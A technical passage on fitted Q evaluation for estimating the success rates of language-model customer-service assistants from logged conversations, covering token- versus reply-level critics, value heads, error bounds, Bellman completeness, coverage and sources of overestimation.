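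Treating each **token** as an action makes the average over the target policy easy to compute. The critic can score all 50,000 possible next tokens in one pass, and the target policy provides a probability for each. This requires access to those probabilities and a shared vocabulary, while reply-level evaluation needs neither. Scoring every token does not add evidence about tokens that are absent from the logs.

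The main drawback of working at the token level is the number of steps. With one-step targets, the outcome of the example session takes 300 rounds to reach the first token, compared with six rounds at the reply level. Errors also accumulate over more rounds. If every regression overshot by 0.002, six rounds would add 0.012 to the opening value and 300 would add 0.6. Zhou and colleagues report that a token-level method, ILQL, took more than ten days to converge on one of their tasks, while imitating the best sessions took less than a day. They also give theoretical reasons to prefer whole replies.

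Ren and colleagues examined 2,048 trajectories from one training run of a search agent. Differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation in a token-level critic's values within a trajectory. This suggests that one value per reply keeps most of what such a critic learns, although the true values may vary differently from the critic's predictions.

Ren and colleagues also give an example where the additional predictions do harm. The first token of a four-token reply determines whether the reward is 0.55 or 0.45. The critic is exact at the start and end of the reply, but it predicts 0.35 after the better token and 0.65 after the worse one. A common way of assigning credit to tokens then favours the worse token. Treating the reply as a single action skips the intermediate predictions and favours the better token. In evaluation, a token-level Bellman target would be computed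 from the same faulty values.

### A discount for every token

A discount factor that is reasonable per reply can shrink later rewards far too much when applied per token. Suppose an assistant solves a problem after ten replies of 50 tokens each. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 for solving it counts as $0.99^9\approx0.91$ if discounted per reply, but only $0.99^{499}\approx0.0066$ if discounted per token.

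The critic then has to distinguish very small values. Success rates of 60% and 70% become about 0.0040 and 0.0046, and confusing the two adds little to the squared-error loss. The discount can also make a less successful assistant score higher because it writes less. For example, an assistant that solves 60% of problems in 300 tokens gets a value of 0.030, five times the 0.0060 of one that solves 90% in 500 tokens.

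To make the two levels comparable, Zhou and colleagues convert a reply-level discount $\gamma$ into $\gamma^{1/L}$ per token, where $L$ is the length of the reply. A discount of 0.95 per reply becomes about 0.999 per token for a 50-token reply. The conversion is exact only when every reply has the same length, so an assistant that writes longer replies would still receive a lower value. Since the retailer wants a success rate, the simplest solution is to set $\gamma=1$ at both levels, which removes any effect of length.

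### Adding a value head to a language model

A language model computes a vector for each token, and its final layer normally turns these vectors into token probabilities. A *value head* is a small network that turns a vector into a single number instead. Jiang and colleagues built their evaluator on RoBERTa, a language model pre-trained on large amounts of text. They kept its encoder and replaced the word-prediction layer with a two-layer value head. They argue that training from scratch would be inadequate because dialogue has so many combinations of states and actions.

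Models such as GPT-2 process text from left to right, so each token's vector depends only on the text up to that point. A value head applied just before the reply can therefore predict the state value $V$, and one applied at the end of the reply can predict $Q$. RoBERTa uses the text on both sides of each token, so predicting $V$ requires leaving the reply out of the input. Zhou and colleagues tried both models as critics. The agent with the RoBERTa critic learned slightly faster at first, but the two agents later performed the same.

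Several heads can share one language model. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses one head to predict the value before a whole reply and another to predict it before each token. The discount factor is 0.95 per turn and 1 per token, so a certain success four turns later is worth about 0.81 at the turn level and 1 at the token level. At the start of a reply, a single head would have to predict both numbers from the same input.

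They compared three critic designs in ALFWorld, where agents carry out household tasks through text, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site:

| Critic | ALFWorld success rate | WebShop success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent critics | 89.3% | 58.4% |
| One language model, one head | 91.4% | 65.0% |
| One language model, two heads | 93.6% | 72.8% |

The shared critic kept only the first two of the original model's 28 transformer blocks. Agents trained with it had higher success rates than agents trained with a 28-block critic, and it reduced the median time spent on the critic from 152.0 to 19.7 seconds per training step on ALFWorld. These experiments measure how well agents performed after training with each critic, not how accurately the critics predicted value. The repeated evaluations used different random seeds to generate text from the same trained agent, so they do not show how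 much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

Much of the other recent work on critics for multi-turn agents also concerns training. Chen and colleagues describe several alternatives. Turn-PPO learns one value per turn, HyGAE trains a single value function on a mixture of turn-level and token-level targets, and AsyPPO uses several smaller critics. These methods learn from new sessions with the agent being trained, and the retailer has no such sessions.

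A critic built as a small network on frozen features can take those features from different models. POISE, another method that Chen and colleagues describe, uses the agent's own internal representations. Computing the features with one common model is safer when evaluating several assistants. If the features came from each assistant's own model, a difference in estimated value could come from the quality of the features instead of the replies.

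### Squared error or classification

Squared error trains the critic to predict the average target. If all targets lie between 0 and 1, the loss normally used for yes-or-no classification has the same optimum. For a target $y$ and prediction $q$, it is

$$-y\log q-(1-y)\log(1-q)$$

The average loss is lowest when $q$ equals the mean of $y$. A sigmoid function on the output keeps every prediction between 0 and 1, whereas a linear value head can produce an impossible success rate such as 1.3. Predictions within this range can still be inaccurate, such as 0.95 for a reply with a true value of 0.4.

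Another approach divides the range of values into bins and predicts a probability for each. With bins at 0, 0.1 and so on up to 1, a target of 0.74 can be represented as 60% on 0.7 and 40% on 0.8. The critic's estimate is the mean of the predicted distribution, not its most probable bin. For example, if a final reply solves the problem 62% of the time, the most probable bin is 1, but the reply's value is 0.62.

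*Q-SFT* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2024) cites work by Farebrother and colleagues that uses classification because regression towards constantly changing targets can be unstable in large networks. This matters less in fitted Q evaluation if the targets stay fixed until each regression has converged, but classification still keeps the estimated success rates between 0 and 1.

### Token probabilities as values

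A new value head starts with random weights and makes no use of the token probabilities that the language model learned in pre-training. Hong and colleagues avoid this by training those probabilities to represent values. Their method, Q-SFT, uses a weighted form of ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The weight on each logged token is its Bellman target, $w$, which lies between 0 and 1. The loss spreads the remaining $1-w$ evenly over all the other tokens. After training, the probability of a token is approximately

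$$p_\theta(a\mid s)\approx w(s,a)\,\pi_b(a\mid s)$$

If the behaviour policy chooses a token half the time and that token has a value of 0.8, its trained probability is about 0.40. Dividing by the behaviour policy's probability recovers 0.8. A separate copy of the language model, fine-tuned on the logs in the usual way, estimates the behaviour policy. The Bellman target uses the same division:

$$w(s,a)=r+\gamma\max_{a'}\frac{p_{\bar\theta}(a'\mid s')}{\pi_b(a'\mid s')}$$

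Because the method takes a maximum, it estimates the value of the best policy. To evaluate a target policy, it would need to average over that policy's next token instead, a variant that Hong and colleagues do not test. This variant would also depend on an estimate of the behaviour policy, which ordinary fitted Q evaluation does not need.

Hong and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and for values above a very small threshold, the trained probability lies between $\pi_b(a\mid s)\,Q^*(s,a)$ and $Q^*(s,a)$, where $Q^*$ is the value under the best policy. For a token with a behaviour probability of 0.01 and a $Q^*$ of 0.8, the range is 0.008 to 0.8, and the lower end gives almost no information about the success rate.

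Dividing by the behaviour probability can introduce errors for rare tokens. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses a token once in 100,000 times, that token has a value of 0.8, and the others average 0.5. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the leftover weight from the other tokens adds about 0.00001 to this token's trained probability. Dividing then gives an estimate of about 1.8, above the maximum success rate of 1.

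In Twenty Questions, where an agent loses one point for each question that is not a correct guess, the Q-SFT agent averaged −13.1, compared with −14.2 for ILQL and −17.3 for ordinary fine-tuning. With a tenth of the data, its advantage over ILQL was greater on larger language models. These results support Q-SFT as a way to train agents, but Hong and colleagues did not test whether its values predict the scores of a given policy.

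### Trained critics and prompted judges

Researchers also call a language model a *critic* when they prompt it to judge a conversation. He et al. use both kinds of critic in one system. For emotional support, their prompted model judges whether the user feels worse, the same or better, or has solved the problem. The system scores these verdicts −1.0, −0.5, 0.1 and 1.0 respectively, and averages ten scores to produce a reward. A separate Q-network, with a value head on RoBERTa, learns to predict the sum of these rewards over a conversation.

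The prompted model judges the state the conversation has reached, while the Q-network predicts future rewards. An evaluator could instead ask a language model to forecast the outcome, but that forecast would not automatically depend on which assistant continues the conversation. If the retailer replaced the assistant after the opening reply, a judge that read only the transcript so far would give the same forecast, whereas fitted Q evaluation would account for the change.

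The judge's scores also depend on the number assigned to each verdict. If six verdicts are "better", three are "the same" and one is "solved", the scale used by He and colleagues gives an average of 0.01. If "the same" were scored as zero, the average would be 0.16.

A prompted judge can supply rewards when customers don't report whether their problem was solved. Fitted Q evaluation then estimates the judge's expected score, including any systematic mistakes. Suppose the new assistant solves 60% of problems, and the judge marks every success and 10% of failures as solved. Even a perfect critic would then estimate a success rate of 64%.

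## What the theory guarantees and what it requires

Fitted Q evaluation passes each round's errors into the next round's targets. Theorists have bounded the final error and identified conditions under which it stays small. The bounds are too loose to use as error bars for a real evaluation, but they show which properties of the logs and the critic matter most.

### One error bound, term by term

Le and colleagues proved an error bound for their algorithm. For rewards instead of costs, and given enough logged transitions, it holds with high probability in this form:

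$$\left|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)\right|\le\frac{\gamma^{1/2}}{(1-\gamma)^{3/2}}\left(\sqrt{C}\,\left(2\varepsilon_{\text{Bell}}+\varepsilon_{\text{reg}}\right)+\frac{2\gamma^{K/2}R}{(1-\gamma)^{1/2}}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of rounds and $R$ is the largest possible reward on one turn.

The regression error, $\varepsilon_{\text{reg}}$, comes from having a limited number of logged transitions. Halving it takes about four times as many, and a more flexible critic needs more to reach the same error.

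The term $\varepsilon_{\text{Bell}}$ depends on the *model class*, which is the set of all functions the critic could become by changing its parameters. Write $\mathcal{T}^{\pi}g$ for the exact Bellman target computed from a critic $g$, with no sampling noise. A class $F$ is *Bellman complete* if it contains $\mathcal{T}^{\pi}g$ for every $g$ in $F$. If it is not, the error is the worst gap between an exact target and the nearest function in the class:

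$$\varepsilon_{\text{Bell}}=\sup_{g\in F}\,\inf_{f\in F}\,\lVert f-\mathcal{T}^{\pi}g\rVert_{\pi}$$

The subscript $\pi$ means the gap is an average over the states and replies that the target policy produces. More logs do not reduce this error.

The coverage coefficient, $C$, measures how much more often a state and reply could occur under a new policy than in the logs. The square root of $C$ multiplies both errors.

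The fraction at the front grows with the horizon, or how far ahead rewards still count. The fraction is about 30 for a discount factor of 0.9, 87 for 0.95 and 995 for 0.99. The last term is the remaining effect of the critic's arbitrary starting values. In a conversation with six assistant turns, this effect disappears after six rounds of fitting, so the term matters only for processes without a fixed end.

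The bound is loose. With a discount factor of 0.95, perfect coverage and a Bellman complete class, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 requires a regression error of about 0.001. That takes on the order of 760,000 transitions, multiplied by a factor for the critic's flexibility, and the retailer has only 60,000.

With $\gamma=1$, which the retailer needs for a success rate, the bound is infinite. Wang, Qi and Wong (2024), in *A Fine-grained Analysis of Fitted Q-evaluation*, give one for undiscounted processes with exactly $T$ turns. For $n$ logged conversations and a linear critic in a Bellman complete class, the error is at most of the order

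$$\sqrt{\frac{T^3\kappa}{n}}+\frac{T^3\log n\,\log T}{n}$$

where $\kappa$ is another coverage coefficient. With many logs the first term dominates. Doubling the length of the conversations multiplies it by about 2.8, and four times as many logs halve it.

### Coverage when the state is a transcript

Zhou and colleagues use a simple form of the coverage coefficient. It is the largest ratio, over all states and replies, between how often the target policy produces a pair and how often the logs contain it:

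$$C_{\nu,\pi}=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\nu(s,a)}$$

In the earlier example of ten sessions, the old assistant opened with reply B 20% of the time and the new one does so 50% of the time, so the ratio is 2.5, the highest of any pair. The coefficient in Le and colleagues' bound is stricter because it covers every sequence of policies, not only the target policy. For free text it is infinite, since some policy writes replies that never appear in the logs.

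The simpler coefficient is also very large when the state is the full transcript. There is only one way to reach a given transcript, so the ratio at turn ten is the product of the probability ratios at all ten turns, which is the same weight importance sampling would use. In the earlier example of short and detailed replies, the coefficient for ten-turn conversations is 1,024. In the worst case, fitted Q evaluation on full transcripts has the same exponential problem as importance sampling.

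Any advantage has to come from the critic's ability to generalise. The coefficient $\kappa$ takes this into account by considering only functions in the model class:

$$\kappa=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\,\sup_{f\in F_t}\frac{\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f(s_t,a_t)]\right)^2}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[f(s_t,a_t)^2]}$$

In the same ten-turn example, $\kappa$ is about 205 for a critic that can assign any value to any transcript, and 2 for one whose values depend only on whether the current reply is short or detailed. But the bound applies to the second critic only if its function class is Bellman complete. Completeness fails if, for example, customers who got several short replies in a row are less likely to be satisfied.

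Wang, Qi and Wong call Bellman completeness a mild condition when the function class contains all sufficiently smooth functions. If the probabilities of the next state change smoothly with the current state, averaging over next states gives a smooth target, so the target is in the class. But their results require the functions to have, roughly, more derivatives than half the number of inputs. For an embedding of 768 numbers, a common size, this means more than 384 derivatives. The results also assume a finite set of actions and logs that cover every region of the state space. These conditions are not mild for conversations, though they may be for a patient's blood pressure and dose. The paper's simulations used a state consisting of one number and two possible actions.

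### Why representing the true Q-function is not enough

A function class is *realizable* if it contains the true Q-function. Realizability is weaker than Bellman completeness and does not prevent the estimates from moving away from the true Q-function as the regression is repeated.

Suppose half of all customers get their problem solved, whatever the assistant writes. If a solved problem scores +1 and an unsolved one −1, every reply has a true Q-value of 0. The retailer has 10,000 conversations with six assistant turns each. At every turn, half of the old assistant's replies contain no clarifying question and half contain one, while the new assistant always asks two. The critic for turn $t$ is $Q_t=w_t x$, where $x$ is the number of clarifying questions in the reply and $w_t$ is a single weight. Setting the weight to 0 at every turn gives the true Q-function exactly.

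At the last turn, by chance, 50.7% of the 5,000 customers who were asked one question have their problem solved. Deviations of this size are normal in a sample of 5,000. The average score is 0.014, so the regression sets $w_6=0.014$, and the critic values the new assistant's two questions at 0.028. This becomes the target for every logged reply at turn five. Replies without a question score 0 whatever the weight, so the regression fits the ones with one question and sets $w_5=0.028$. Two questions are now worth 0.056, and the value keeps doubling:

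| Turn | Weight | Value of two questions, $Q_t=w_tx$ | Value of two questions, $Q_t=b_t+w_tx$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.014 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.056 | 0.028 |
| 4 | 0.056 | 0.112 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.112 | 0.224 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.448 | 0.896 | 0.028 |

An average score of 0.896 corresponds to a success rate of 94.8%, but the true rate is 50%. If 49.3% of those customers had had their problems solved instead, the estimate would have been 5.2%. More logs would reduce the initial error, but each additional turn doubles it, so every extra turn requires four times as many logs for the same accuracy.

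The cause is a lack of Bellman completeness. The exact target is the same for all replies at a given turn, but the critic can't assign the same nonzero value to replies with different numbers of questions. The last column shows the result of adding a constant, $b_t$, assuming that exactly half of the customers who were asked no question at the last turn had their problem solved. The critic still extrapolates from one question to two at the last turn, but it then fits each earlier target exactly. The estimated success rate is 51.4% for conversations of any length.

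Enlarging the critic's function class can break Bellman completeness. In this example, a class containing only the critic that always predicts 0 is complete. Adding the weight breaks completeness, and adding the constant restores it. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, note that this can happen in general, because a larger class also has to contain the exact targets of all its new functions. Le and colleagues expect a sufficiently expressive class to make $\varepsilon_{\text{Bell}}$ small. That is plausible for a large language model trained in full, but such a flexible critic also needs much better coverage. Le and colleagues add that one can't, in general, estimate $\varepsilon_{\text{Bell}}$, so the retailer could not check this condition directly.

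### An exponential lower bound

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove that in some problems no algorithm can avoid this growth in error. Their critic is linear, so its value is a weighted sum of $d$ features of the state and reply. They assume that the true Q-function of *every* policy has this form, and that the logs vary as evenly as possible across all the features. For a single turn, this is enough for ordinary regression to work well. For $H$ turns, there are decision processes in which any algorithm needs on the order of

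$$\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)^{H}$$

logged samples per turn to estimate the policy value to within a constant error.

At each turn of the construction there are $d/2$ ordinary states and one special state, which never appears in the logs. Its features are the sum of the ordinary states' features, divided by $\sqrt{d/2}$. If the ordinary states all have the same value, the special state's value is $\sqrt{d/2}$ times as large, because value is linear in the features. The value grows by this factor at every turn.

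With eight features, the factor is 2. Two versions of a six-turn process can then produce logs that differ only in the distribution of the final reward, which is either +1 or −1. If the two rewards are equally likely, the policy value is 0, and if +1 has a probability of 50.8%, the policy value is 1. Distinguishing the two versions takes on the order of $4^6=4{,}096$ samples of the final turn. For ten turns it takes about a million, and for six turns with 768 features about $3\times10^{15}$.

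These figures apply to the hardest processes the assumptions allow, and customer service dialogues may be easier. The theorem also allows any data distribution at each turn, whereas real logs come from a behaviour policy. Wang, Foster and Kakade prove another exponential lower bound for data collected by a policy, but only under a weaker assumption about which Q-functions the features can represent.

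They identify two conditions under which linear fitted Q evaluation does work. One is Bellman completeness for the target policy, combined with logs that vary in every feature. The other is a small shift between the logged replies and the target policy's replies. Take the feature vectors $\phi$ of the logged replies at turn $h$, and those of the target policy's replies at the same turn, after logged histories. The shift at that turn is the smallest $C_h$, with a minimum of 1, for which

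$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\left[\phi\phi^{\top}\right]\preceq C_h\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{logged}}\left[\phi\phi^{\top}\right]$$

This means that, in any direction of feature space, the average squared size of the target replies' features is at most $C_h$ times that of the logged replies' features. The bound on the squared error contains the product of the $C_h$ factors over all turns. Over six turns, this product is about 1.8 if each factor is 1.1 and 64 if each is 2. In the example with clarifying questions, each factor is 8.

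The retailer can estimate these factors from data it already has, which it cannot do for $\varepsilon_{\text{Bell}}$. With a frozen embedding, it needs only the logged replies and the replies the new assistant wrote for the Bellman targets, and no customer has to respond to the new assistant's replies.

### Experiments with pre-trained features

Offline methods can also be unstable with features learned by real neural networks, not just with those in the worst-case construction. In *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021) tested offline methods on features from pre-trained networks across a range of tasks. Errors grew substantially even though the networks had learned the features on the same tasks, which should have made them favourable. The methods were stable only when the data distribution was extremely close to that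 of the target policy.

The same problem could affect critics such as the one in *Robust Critics*, which fits a linear layer to a frozen language model. If features learned on the task itself did not prevent errors from growing, there is little reason to expect that a general text embedding will, since it was not trained to predict whether customers get their refunds. A good fit to observed outcomes is not enough, because the embedding must also support accurate predictions of the Bellman targets, including those based on the new assistant's replies.

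The amount of error growth does not carry over, because it depends on the number of turns, the features and the shift between policies. Errors have fewer steps in which to grow in a six-turn support conversation than in a task with hundreds of steps. A language model may also give similar embeddings to differently worded replies with the same meaning, so the shift in feature space can be much smaller than the shift in text. Training the whole language model as the critic changes the features in every round, and results for fixed features do not show whether this makes the estimate more or less stable.

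### Completeness and coverage for tokens and replies

Zhou and colleagues prove that treating each token as an action, rather than each reply, leaves the coverage coefficient unchanged, even though there are far fewer tokens than possible replies. Suppose the target policy gives the two tokens of a reply probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, while the behaviour policy gives them 0.3 and 0.2. The ratio of target to behaviour probability is 3 after the first token and 12 after the second. The ratio of 12 applies to a reply-level critic and also to a token-level critic, because the token-level critic's state at the second token includes the first. The largest ratio is therefore the same at both levels, provided the token-level data come from splitting the same logged replies.

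Their other lemma shows that a model class that is Bellman complete at the token level is also complete at the reply level. The reply-level target for a 50-token reply comes from applying the token-level Bellman step 50 times. If each step gives a function in the class, the final result is also in the class. The reverse does not follow, because a class can contain the final result without containing all the intermediate functions. Completeness is therefore a weaker requirement for reply-level critics than for token-level ones.

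Zhou and colleagues also compare how precisely the two kinds of critic estimate a reply's *advantage*, which is its Q-value minus the average Q-value of the policy's replies in that state. For replies of up to $L$ tokens, the upper bound on the error is about $\gamma\sqrt{L}$ times as large for token-level critics as for reply-level critics. With $\gamma=0.95$ and 50 tokens, this factor is 6.7. The actual errors could differ by less, and the result concerns advantages, not policy values. Still, together with the completeness result, it favours reply-level critics for evaluation.

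### Reweighting the regression

Van der Laan and Kallus propose a version of fitted Q evaluation that does not need Bellman completeness. They note that applying the Bellman equation to two critics brings their values closer together when the difference is measured over the states and replies that the target policy produces. The regression, however, minimises error over the logged states and replies. A regression that fits the logs well can therefore push the critics further apart on the target policy's replies, as happened with the clarifying questions.

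Their solution is to keep the same Bellman targets but give each logged transition a weight in the regression:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w(s_i,a_i)\left(y_i-Q_\theta(s_i,a_i)\right)^2,\qquad w(s,a)=\frac{d_\beta(s,a)}{\nu(s,a)}$$

Here $\nu$ is the distribution of states and replies in the logs. The *occupancy* $d_\beta$ is the distribution of states and replies when the target policy takes over from randomly chosen logged states, with later turns discounted by $\beta$.

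Weighting still needs coverage. In the example with clarifying questions, it cannot help because no logged reply contains two questions. Suppose instead that 5% of the old assistant's replies at each turn contain two questions, with the rest split evenly between none and one. With the single-weight critic and ordinary regression, errors grow by a factor of 1.7 per turn, and the standard error of the estimated success rate is about 17 percentage points. If the regression counts only the two-question replies, their value at each turn equals the target exactly, and the error stops growing. The standard error falls to about 2 points, even though only 500 replies per turn have a nonzero weight.

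In the general theorem, each round multiplies the distance between two critics by at most $\gamma/\sqrt{\beta}$, where $\beta$ must lie between $\gamma^2$ and 1. When both discounts, $\gamma$ and $\beta$, are 0.95, this factor is about 0.975. When $\gamma=1$, no valid $\beta$ exists, so the theorem does not cover the retailer's undiscounted success rate. Weighting each turn separately, as in the example, is a natural alternative for conversations of limited length, but the proof does not cover it.

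If the weights are exact, the model class does not have to be Bellman complete. If they are estimates, the extra error depends on the product of the error in the weights and the distance between the Bellman targets and the model class. Inaccurate weights therefore add little error when the class is almost complete.

In small problems where van der Laan and Kallus could calculate the exact weights, the weighted method remained stable while the ordinary one converged slowly or diverged. They also tested estimated weights on a version of CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Over 50 datasets of 25,000 transitions, weighting reduced the average error in the policy value from 6.00 to 5.15 and helped in 44 of the datasets, a consistent but modest gain. The effective sample size after weighting was typically 76% of the original, which suggests that the two policies behaved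 fairly similarly.

The data needed to estimate the weights are easy to obtain for text. The weight estimator uses the logged replies and the target policy's replies to the same transcripts, and the retailer has already generated the target policy's replies for the Bellman targets. It doesn't need rewards or the behaviour policy's probabilities. The same ratios can also be used to estimate the policy value directly.

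Getting accurate weights is much harder. The guarantee for this estimator requires the true weights to be bounded above and to stay above zero. For full transcripts, each weight is a mixture of the products of probability ratios over the last turn, the last two turns, and so on, so the weights would be nearly as unstable as those of importance sampling. The proof also assumes a finite set of actions and a convex model class, meaning that any average of two critics in the class is also in it. Ordinary neural networks do not meet the convexity condition, although a linear layer on a frozen embedding does.

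The retailer could more realistically estimate weights from dialogue acts and the turn number, or from a short embedding. These weights would correct for the new assistant asking more questions, but not for differences in wording. To limit the influence of extreme weights, van der Laan and Kallus suggest raising the estimated weights to a power between 0 and 1, where 0 gives ordinary fitted Q evaluation and 1 gives the fully weighted version.

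## How unseen replies produce errors and overestimates

When the logs lack the replies that a new assistant would give, the error bounds for fitted Q evaluation become very large or infinite. The bounds do not indicate whether an estimate will be too high or too low. That depends on how the critic estimates the value of the missing replies and on how the engineers arrived at the new assistant.

### A reply with no logged outcome

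In the worked example, the target policy opened with A or B equally often and then always gave reply C. Its success rate, estimated from the ten sessions, was 0.625. Suppose that at $s_2$, after opening B, the policy now gives C half the time and a new reply, E, the other half. The old assistant never gave E there, so no session contains a customer's response to it.

Fitted Q evaluation needs a value for E anyway, because the Bellman target for B averages over the target policy's next replies. If the critic's value for E is $x$, then

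$$Q(s_0,B)=0.5\times0.50+0.5x=0.25+0.5x$$

Opening A is still worth 0.75, so the estimate for the whole policy is

$$0.5\times0.75+0.5\times(0.25+0.5x)=0.50+0.25x$$

| Critic's value for E, $x$ | Value of B at $s_0$ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.725 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The estimate can be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.75, and the logs contain no evidence for one row over another. The training loss is the same in every row because no logged transition contains E and the critic can match the target for B exactly, whatever $x$ is. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) makes the general point that a small Bellman error, the gap between a critic's values and its own Bellman targets, does not imply accurate values when the data lack relevant transitions. In the paper's experiments, three methods ranked differently by Bellman error than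 by accuracy, even with a million transitions from the policy under evaluation.

If the critic is a table, $x$ is the starting value of the entry for E. Nothing updates that entry, so the estimate is 0.50 if it starts at zero and 0.725 if it starts at 0.9. Starting values made no difference in the original example because logged outcomes replaced all the relevant ones. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) proves that in Q-learning, which estimates the value of the best policy, an unlogged action likewise counts as if it ended the episode with a reward equal to its starting value.

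A neural critic instead bases $x$ on replies that it represents as similar to E. If E resembles C, $x$ might be about 0.50. If E resembles D, which succeeded once in four sessions, $x$ might be about 0.25 and the estimate might be 0.56.

Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, describe how such errors reach earlier turns by treating each one as an extra reward. Let $\varepsilon(s,a)$ be the amount by which the critic's value for a reply exceeds its exact Bellman target. Then

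$$\hat Q^{\pi}(s,a)-Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,\varepsilon(s_k,a_k)\,\middle|\,s_t=s,\ a_t=a\right]$$

The total error is therefore the sum of the errors in a conversation, averaged over the target policy's conversations. E occurs in a quarter of these conversations, so $x$ has a coefficient of 0.25. If E's true success rate is 0.40 and the critic's value for it is 0.90, the estimate is too high by $0.25\times0.50=0.125$.

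E is the last reply of its session, so $x$ only has to predict one customer response. If E came earlier, the logs would also lack every transcript that could follow it. Fitted Q evaluation computes targets only at logged states, so a single extrapolated value would have to account for the rest of the conversation.

### Extrapolation error can go either way

Fujimoto and colleagues attribute extrapolation error to missing data, as with E, to too little data, and to the way the regression weights the logs. Only two sessions contain C at $s_2$, and one success out of two is weak evidence about its true success rate. The regression gives most weight to the old assistant's most common replies, so the critic may fit poorly on replies that are rare in the logs but common under the target policy.

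Each of these errors can make the estimate too high or too low, as Fujimoto and colleagues point out. In the earlier example with clarifying questions, chance alone determined whether the estimate was far too high or far too low. A critic might also give every unfamiliar reply roughly the average logged value. It would then underestimate an assistant whose new replies are better than average and overestimate one whose new replies are worse.

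Estimates that are not too high on average can still be useless if their errors are large. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used fitted Q evaluation to score 20 policies on each of 32 tasks with continuous actions. The correlation between estimated and actual returns averaged 0.01, which the paper attributes to wild extrapolation. Adding a penalty against overestimation raised the correlation to 0.37. Extrapolation therefore probably caused part of the problem, but most of the variation remained unexplained.

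### Taking a maximum pushes estimates up

Suppose two replies both have a true value of 0.50, and the critic's estimate for each is independently 0.40 or 0.60 with equal probability. Each estimate is correct on average, but the larger of the two is 0.60 three times out of four, so its average is $0.75\times0.60+0.25\times0.40=0.55$. This *maximisation bias* arises because taking the maximum selects the reply with the more positive error.

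The bias grows with the number of replies. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, give its size for $m$ replies with equal true values and independent errors spread evenly between $-e$ and $e$:

$$e\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

When scores have errors of up to 0.10, taking the maximum overestimates the value by an average of 0.033 with two replies and 0.078 with eight. In a conversation with six assistant turns, the estimate for the opening reply depends on five successive maxima. If each turn adds new errors of this size, a true value of 0.50 becomes an estimate of about 0.89 with eight replies per turn. Averaging the eight scores in the Bellman target, instead of taking their maximum, removes this bias.

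A more flexible critic can make overestimation bias worse. Van Hasselt and colleagues fitted polynomials to exact values at a few states, for ten actions that were all equally good. The more flexible polynomials matched the value at every sampled state but were less accurate between those states, so the maximum over the ten actions was further above the true value. A large language model fitted to a few thousand conversations could have the same problem.

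Live training partly corrects maximisation bias, because the agent tries the overvalued action and observes the result. An offline agent can't try the action, so it doesn't get this correction. Fujimoto and colleagues trained an agent to control a simulated hopping robot, using a million transitions from an expert. The agent soon chose actions the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

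Double Q-learning reduces the overestimation bias by using one set of values to choose the action and another to score it. If the two sets have independent errors, an action overvalued in the first is no more likely than any other to be overvalued in the second. Van Hasselt and colleagues' version for deep networks scores the action with the frozen target network. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes this as only a partial remedy, because the target network is an older copy of the network that chooses the action.

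*Doubly Optimal Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that plain fitted Q evaluation is not prone to overestimation, because it takes no maximum and does not change the policy. This is right about the algorithm, but the engineers may already have taken a maximum when they trained or selected the policy.

### When the policy and its evaluator share errors

Suppose that replies C and D at $s_1$ both solve the problem half the time, and the old assistant gave each of them in four sessions. By chance, one usually has more successes than the other, and the engineers build an assistant that always gives that one. Fitted Q evaluation on the same eight sessions then returns that reply's logged success rate, which averages 64%. With eight fresh sessions, the average would be 50%. The estimate is 14 points too high on average because the same chance results were used to choose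 the policy and to score it. This happens even though both replies have logged outcomes and the evaluation contains no maximum.

Errors on unlogged replies can have the same effect. Suppose E solves the problem 40% of the time at $s_2$, but its wording resembles that of successful replies elsewhere, so a critic values it at 0.90. A policy trained against this critic will always give E at $s_2$. If the evaluator uses the same logs and language model, it may also value E at 0.90 and estimate the new policy's value at $0.5\times0.75+0.5\times0.90=0.825$, while the true value is 0.575. If the first critic had valued E at 0.10, the policy would have kept giving C, and the evaluator's error on E would not have affected the estimate. Training against a critic therefore favors replies it overvalues over those it undervalues.

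Brandfonbrener and colleagues call this *iterative error exploitation* when training alternates between fitting a critic and improving the policy on the same data. If every critic fitted to those data makes similar errors, the policy learns to maximise the true reward plus the error. To test this on a simulated running robot, the researchers tracked 1,000 state-action pairs during training and ran the policy three times from each to estimate the true values. The training critic overestimated these values. Critics trained from scratch on separate data did not show the same upward bias, although their squared error also tended to grow as the policy moved away from the one that collected the data.

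Fresh logs therefore reduce the bias more than the inaccuracy. For the retailer, they would remove the shared luck in the C and D example, but not necessarily the error on E, because new logs from the old assistant would not contain E either. A second critic built on a different language model might give E a different value. Even if the two critics agreed, that would not be evidence that either was right, because neither would have been trained on any customer's response to E.

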